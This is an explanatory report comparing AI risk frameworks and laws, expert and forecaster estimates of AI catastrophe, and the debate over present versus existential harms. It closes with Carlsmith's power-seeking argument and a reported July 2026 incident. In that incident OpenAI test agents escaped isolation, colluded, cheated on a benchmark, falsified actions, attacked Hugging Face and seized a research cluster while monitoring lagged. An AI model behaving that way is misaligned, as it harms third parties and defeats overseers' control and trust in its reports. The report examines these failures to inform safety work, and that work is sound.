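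The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers these risks. Its Appendix 1 specifies four that every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

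Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

Six further characteristics contribute to the judgement, but a risk need not have all of them. It may grow with the model's capabilities or with the number of people the model reaches. It may strike faster than anyone can respond, trigger a cascade of other risks, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. Its impact may also be asymmetric, so that a few people or events can do disproportionate harm.

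The slow takeover is more likely to qualify as a risk under the Code than under OpenAI's tests. The Code includes concentration of power among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their list of risks. The takeover plausibly has all three essential characteristics, although a developer could argue that it results from who owns AI in general and is not specific to the most advanced models. It is slow, but it grows with capability and reach, is hard to reverse, and lets a few people affect everyone else. Being hard to measure does not exclude it either, because a developer may use other criteria for any risk outside the four specified ones if measurable tiers of risk are unsuitable.

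However, the developer decides whether such a risk is systemic and, as CSET notes, how much risk is acceptable. CSET also criticises how little of the reasoning the public will see, since companies have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. A company that does not want to examine its own power could probably avoid doing so.

Signatories must define measurable tiers for the four specified risks, including manipulation, which European rules put back on OpenAI's list before the company had worked out how to measure it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and European law. It covers manipulation and loss of control, which OpenAI does not track as separate categories in its earlier framework. OpenAI describes three tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. It gives none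 for manipulation, and suggests that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That may be right, but the approach, at least as described in this public summary, is hard to reconcile with the wording of the Code.

### The statutes in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

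- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and the lawful activity of the federal government.

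The single-incident rule may matter more than the 50-person threshold. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent steals $2,000 from each of a million people over three years. The total loss is $2 billion, but a court might treat this as a million small incidents, none of them catastrophic. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property in one afternoon would clearly qualify as catastrophic.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework describing how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. It does not prescribe particular tests or safeguards. California's Department of Technology will review some definitions every year, such as what counts as a frontier model. Its mandate does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators will have to add any new kind of danger.

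The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a nearly identical definition, but adds that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an earlier version set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

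### How the thresholds compare

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks, like OpenAI's, depend mainly on what a model can do. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity and reserves its strictest governance for threats that reach a "critical capability level". It added "tracked capability levels" in some areas in April 2026. Its framework covers harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind added a few months after OpenAI removed it from its own list. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that greatly accelerates AI research.

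| Document | Minimum harm | Main risks named | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Company policy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead or $1 billion in one incident | The EU Code's four | Company policy written to meet legal duties |
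| Google DeepMind | Depends on capability levels | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Company policy |
| Anthropic | Depends on capability thresholds | Include chemical and biological weapons and accelerated AI research | Company policy |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law |
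| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion, in one incident | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Grey and Segerie's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 16 million times the statutory figure of 50. A low threshold is sensible in a law about reporting and transparency, because officials want to hear about a disaster well before it threatens civilisation. But it means that a risk of killing 60 people and a risk of killing everyone have the same legal status, so the statutory definition doesn't help a company decide how to divide its safety budget between them.

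### What the lists leave out

Risks that are hard to measure tend to stay that way, because companies build tests mainly for the risks they already track. OpenAI's Research Categories are a reasonable answer, since the company has promised to develop tests for everything on that list. Concentration of power is on neither that list nor OpenAI's list of tracked risks, so the company has made no such promise about it.

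Slow harms are also easy to miss. Suppose governments and companies hand over slightly more of their decisions to AI systems every year, until no one understands the work well enough to take it back. People may agree to each step for good reasons, and no step injures anybody. The state laws would not treat any of this as a reportable incident, although the result could be a permanent loss of control. The EU Code does better because it explicitly includes loss of control and treats speed as only a contributing factor. But its signatories assess one model at a time, while this dependence builds up over many models from several companies.

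The most striking omission is war between states. Two nuclear powers might both fear that the other's military AI is about to make their weapons useless, and one of them might attack first. Such a war is plausible, and it would be severe and irremediable. But it would probably fail OpenAI's net new test, because the same countries could have fought a nuclear war in 2021. It would also fail the measurability test, because the danger comes from what each government believes about the other. Under SB 53, the war would count only if a frontier model had contributed to it by doing one of the three listed things.

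The AI Act's military exclusion explains part of this gap in Europe. Article 2 exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's targeting software is therefore outside the Act, even if a mistake it makes starts a war. But a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public still has duties under the Act for that model, even if a defence ministry also buys it. That company could in principle examine whether its model makes war more likely, but war is not among the four specified risks or the Code's further examples.

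SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt the federal government's lawful activity, which presumably includes most American military use. But OpenAI's framework has no military exemption and does not list war either, so legal exemptions cannot be the main reason war is left out. A more basic reason is that all these documents govern companies and concern what a particular model can do, while whether a war breaks out depends mostly on governments.

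### The case for a short list

Defenders of short lists can reply that a duty is useful only if someone can tell when a company has broken it. An inspector can check whether a developer ran the biological tests it promised, but it is much harder to check whether the developer thought carefully enough about the global balance of power. A long list of vague duties might also encourage companies to write long documents covering every risk while taking few precautions.

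Political pressure also favours narrow, specific criteria. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's governor had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach". If legislators had insisted on including war and the concentration of power, they might have ended up with no law.

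Specific duties give regulators something they can enforce. New York will be able to fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, and a failure is easier to prove if the framework sets definite thresholds. The EU Code requires companies to set their risk tiers in advance, so they cannot quietly raise their risk tolerance just before a release.

Even a short list is hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The fines are also small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each one after that, and Anthropic took in $3 million roughly every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also write a framework so loose that it is hard to violate.

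Enforceability is a good reason to keep legal duties short and specific. It is a weaker reason for a company to ignore other dangers, since OpenAI can study a risk without giving anyone the power to punish it for doing so badly. It hardly applies to philanthropic funders and independent researchers, who enforce nothing, so the absence of war or a slow takeover from these lists should not deter them if they think the expected harm is high.

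## How experts and forecasters rank AI risks

Funders and researchers who can choose their own priorities still need some idea of how likely each danger is. Most estimates come from surveys of experts and forecasters. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, partly because the surveys asked different people about very different events.

### A panel of 272 experts

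Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies.

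The 24 risks come from the review by Slattery and colleagues and range from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and misaligned AI. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems and 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. An expert who gave 50 points to level 3, 30 to level 4 and 20 to level 5 would have an average severity of 3.7 and a 20% probability of catastrophe. The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

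| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
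| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

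| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

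"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether they cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. This category overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", which covers only the use of AI as a weapon by people. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

The order of these five means little, since their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and all the intervals overlap. The choice of measure matters more. Misalignment is not in the top five, although the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. False information has the higher average because the experts expect it to do more harm at levels below catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is the better measure for someone who cares mainly about the worst outcomes, and it ranks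 misalignment above false information.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall probability, because they never asked the experts for one and the outcomes are probably correlated. A single AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under several of the risks. Treating the 18 risks as independent would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that calculation ignores this overlap.

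Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe still exceeded 10% for five risks: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It stayed above 5% for all 24 risks.

The differences between the two scenarios may indicate how tractable each risk is. The experts thought that modest efforts would more than halve the danger from competitive dynamics but reduce the danger from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks that start higher have more room to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, since competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell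 by as many points. But the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert had to imagine their own set of measures, and nobody estimated how well any particular measure would work.

The researchers also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Even the top choice got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the experts had picked at random. The experts agreed more about who should act, assigning most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

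### Why the top level is too broad

The Delphi study has a serious weakness as a guide to whether extinction should come first, because its highest level covers both a cyberattack that costs $100 billion but kills nobody and the death of everyone on Earth. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 lives. The threshold of a million deaths is a hundred times worse than that, and extinction is 8,000 times worse than a million deaths, even counting only people alive today.

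A risk with a 20% chance of causing a $150 billion loss would score higher than an otherwise similar risk with a 10% chance of causing extinction, even though the expected harm from the second is more than 250,000 times greater. The study therefore cannot show whether its experts regard dangerous capabilities as a threat to humanity or as a source of large losses for banks and insurers.

The financial threshold is also low compared with losses that already occur. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that Americans told the FBI of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI causes only part of those losses. An expert who counted total losses over the period, rather than damage from one event, could expect fraud to reach the top level without anything unusual happening.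 The same may be true of environmental harm and unemployment, which would help to explain why their estimates remain above 10% even with mitigations.

Saeri and colleagues are open about this. They first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some existing damage exceeded that. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. They also say that permanent authoritarian rule may belong with 100 million deaths rather than with 1 million. Some crudeness was hard to avoid because they were comparing very different kinds of harm.

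The choice of categories affects the ranking too. War between states is not one of the 24 risks, though parts of it fall under weapons and competitive dynamics. Automated AI research appears only as one item in the definition of dangerous capabilities. Yet Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers from frontier developers took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than the academics did.

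### Estimates of extinction and mass death

Other surveys ask directly about the worst outcomes. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. One version of the extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

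AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that it covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Opinion probably changed less than the apparent doubling of the median within a year suggests. DailyAI reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents had already given at least 10% in 2023, depending on the version of the question. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% straight to 10%.

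From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who had proven records of accurate prediction. Participants argued with each other before settling on their answers, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median expert gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. The two groups still disagreed after months of argument. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

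The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The panel gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

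| Survey | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities (1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent) | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Persuasion tournament | AI kills 800 million people | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Persuasion tournament | AI causes extinction | 2100 | About 3% (experts), 0.4% (superforecasters) |
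| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.08% |
| Same | Same | 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 1% |
| Same | Same | 2100 | 10% |

The estimates for rapid progress are now more useful than those for slow progress, because AI in late 2026 is already more than an assistant. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% if progress is slow. These shares can help a funder choose between AI and other dangers, such as pandemics, but they don't help with choosing among AI risks.

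The panel's views on smaller disasters are more useful for that. The experts and superforecasters most often expected a major harmful event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, with transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The panel also gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. By this measure, political harm is much more likely than mass death, though losing two democracies is a far smaller disaster than permanent dictatorship everywhere.

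### Why the numbers differ so much

Estimates vary most with the size of the event. The Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The figure for the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by the same date was 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. These answers, from the same panel in the same month, differ by a factor of 12 to 62.

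The deadline matters almost as much. With slow progress, the chance of an AI catastrophe rises 25-fold between 2030 and 2100. Individual researchers' public estimates often use different deadlines too. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported an estimate for the next decade by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives this estimate alongside two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but named no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's and Irving's estimates could be fully consistent, since a risk of just over 10% in the first decade might well reach 50% in the long run.

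Researchers also summarise the answers differently. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Institute reports medians. A few very high answers can pull the mean far above the median, as in the 2023 survey, where the mean was three times the median for the same question.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey, and their median was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference largely to self-selection, since people who attend such events tend to be worried already, although the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced since the survey.

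The Delphi study may have a milder form of the same problem. Some of its experts nominated themselves, and the panel rated only risks in their own specialities, which people often choose because they worry about those risks. A rough comparison suggests their estimates are high. The Institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that their smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, this gives about a 16% chance by that date. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi study's broader definition of harm and its use of means explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

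Rewording a question can change the answer even when the meaning barely changes. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. A machine that does every task better than a person could presumably do every job. Yet the researchers gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. People who give such inconsistent answers about AI's abilities may not have stable views on extinction either. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI could cause it.

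People who run surveys can misread their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that its panel gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of events. The Institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

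None of this explains the disagreement within the tournament, where everyone had the same definition and deadline and still gave answers that differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Grey and Segerie also list widely different estimates from well-known researchers, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Better surveys will not settle these disagreements, because they are about how AI will develop and how hard it will be to control.

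The disagreement matters less for where extinction ranks than for how much to spend on preventing it. In the earlier example of expected deaths, extinction ranked first as long as its probability was above one in 40,000. The median superforecaster's estimate is more than 150 times that threshold, and the median expert's is more than 1,000 times. But a 10% risk justifies much more spending than a 0.4% risk.

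### How accurate have the forecasters been?

Forecasting accuracy can be measured only on questions that have resolved. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Many people had preferred the superforecasters' much lower estimates of extinction risk because of the superforecasters' track record. The result weakens that reason for preferring them, but it gives no reason to prefer the experts' estimates either.

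Forecasters who worry about AI predicted its progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their median forecasts for five tests of AI research ability were mostly right. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

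This is decent evidence that these forecasters understand how fast AI is improving, but weak evidence that they can predict whether it will kill people, which depends on how developers, governments and the systems themselves behave in situations that have never occurred. A forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction at 3% and one who puts it at 0.4% both expect humanity to survive, so another decade of survival would barely help show who is right. Forecasts of smaller disasters offer a better test. If no AI-driven event has killed 50 people or done $100 billion of damage by 2035, the experts who gave it roughly a 31% chance will look slightly too pessimistic, and their forecasts about larger events will deserve a little less weight.

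### The dispute over present harms

Some critics think that attention to extinction comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this argument in a 2023 article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The same year, the editors of Nature urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Earlier, in 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned that misguided fears about AI could send resources to the wrong problems.

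The harms they have in mind include hiring software that rejects qualified people because of their race, fraudsters who imitate a relative's voice, and employers who use AI to cut pay or watch their staff. These harms have identifiable victims, and regulators often know what would help. A parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for hiring software. Some critics also argue, as an opinion piece in Undark did, that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies less than repairing the damage they do now.

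A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats, such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material, although it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which discusses the committee's warning, argues that even this debate over nearer and catastrophic threats neglects poorer countries. It gives the example of Kenya, where political misinformation was doing damage before chatbots existed. It criticises wealthy countries for treating extinction as the most important risk while overlooking suffering that is already happening elsewhere.

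The critics are right that present harms are better documented and that a guessed probability should not automatically outrank a measured one. Their claim that attention to catastrophic risks distracts from present harms is a separate one, which researchers can test.

### Testing the claim about distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such narratives make people less concerned about immediate harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. No one took part more than once.

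The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

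The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. If the critics are right, these ratings should have fallen.

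The best evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms comes from the second experiment. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment repeated the test with more people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points. In all groups of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

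AI researchers also seem able to worry about both immediate and existential risks. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% expressed concern about deepfakes, more than for any other scenario, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues more generally that people who worry about one AI risk usually worry about others too. Gilardi was more cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, saying that public debate should not be "either-or" and needs an understanding of both.

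The experiments provide much less evidence about funding and policy. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, but grant-makers have limited money. The results also record what people thought immediately after reading five headlines. Years of news coverage or a lobbying campaign aimed at a few dozen legislators might have a different effect. The researchers collected some data on support for AI policies, but their published analysis covers only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

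Researchers could test directly whether attention to extinction risk displaces work on present harms. They could check whether grants for work on discrimination fell after May 2023, when leading scientists and company heads signed a statement calling it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, or whether legislatures then held fewer hearings on fraud and employment. The answer may differ between institutions. A foundation that exists to prevent extinction would probably not have paid for research on hiring software, so its grants take little from that field. A regulator with a fixed staff has to choose which risks to work on, unless one rule addresses both kinds, as the EU Code of Practice partly does.

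A company's safety team faces the same choice as the regulator. If it moves two engineers from fraud detection to testing for biological weapons risks, it will catch less fraud, regardless of how the public views either danger.

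## Routes to human extinction or permanent loss of control

Anyone who gives AI a 5% chance of ending human control has some sequence of events in mind, and every step must happen for it to end in disaster. An AI system might escape its developers' control and take power, a terrorist might use AI to make a pathogen, a few people might use it to seize a government, or people might slowly become unnecessary to the economy. These sequences can be stopped at different points, so work that blocks one may do nothing about another.

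### Misaligned AI that gains power

Power is useful for almost any purpose. An AI system that plans to maximise a company's sales over ten years will fail if somebody switches it off in the second year, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't hate people or value its own survival. Money and computing power would help it too. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it up, whereas a capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction.

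Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, broke this route into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% | Progress stalls |
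| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Narrow tools that do not plan work just as well |
| 3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would do so but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing remove the tendency |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures prompt people to fix the problem first |
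| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People contain the systems |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems create a good future anyway |

Multiplying the six figures gives 5.1%. Alignment research mainly tries to lower the third figure. If it fell from 40% to 10%, the total would fall to 1.3%, and if it rose to 80%, the total would be about 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, which makes the first premise much more likely. Setting it to 100% and keeping the other figures the same raises the total to 7.9%. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on their own, so the second premise could also be set to 100%, raising the total to 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

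Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable. His low-end inputs gave about 1% and his high-end inputs about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Using many premises can also bias the total downward, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. For example, six premises at 80% each give 26%, while ten give 11%. Carlsmith tried compressing his argument into three premises and again got about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. His total also omits cases where one premise fails and the catastrophe happens anyway, for example because somebody builds such a system out of scientific curiosity.

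The fifth premise concerns whether people could still stop a disaster that had already begun. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of ending human control. Governments might respond with recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban, and Carlsmith notes that people have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. But this response could come too late if AI improves very quickly. Careful developers might also lose out to careless ones, and a system might behave well for years after release because it would gain nothing by misbehaving sooner.

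### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

When Carlsmith wrote, there were no highly capable agents to observe. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into teams. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

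These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

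The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answers by cheating. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

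The agents METR studied collected passwords and administrator rights because these helped them cheat, which is Carlsmith's mechanism on a small scale. Nothing METR found suggests that they wanted power for its own sake. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks and believes this habit spread to situations where it had not allowed cooperation.

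The agents were very capable in some ways and clumsy in others. They divided up the work, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. About 7% of the agent records METR examined contained falsified actions, mostly small and obvious tests of a technique for deceiving the scorer. The agents also interfered with each other's work, and they never found a general method of deceiving the scorer during the week METR studied.

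Containment failed for longer than it should have. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. The agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July. Hugging Face, the victim, cut off their access on 13 July, before OpenAI knew about the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July. These agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so a group that did try to hide might have continued for much longer.

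The test conditions probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, asked the agents to break into software, and given them many tasks that may have had no solution. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and warns that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. However, the behaviour was not unique to one test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

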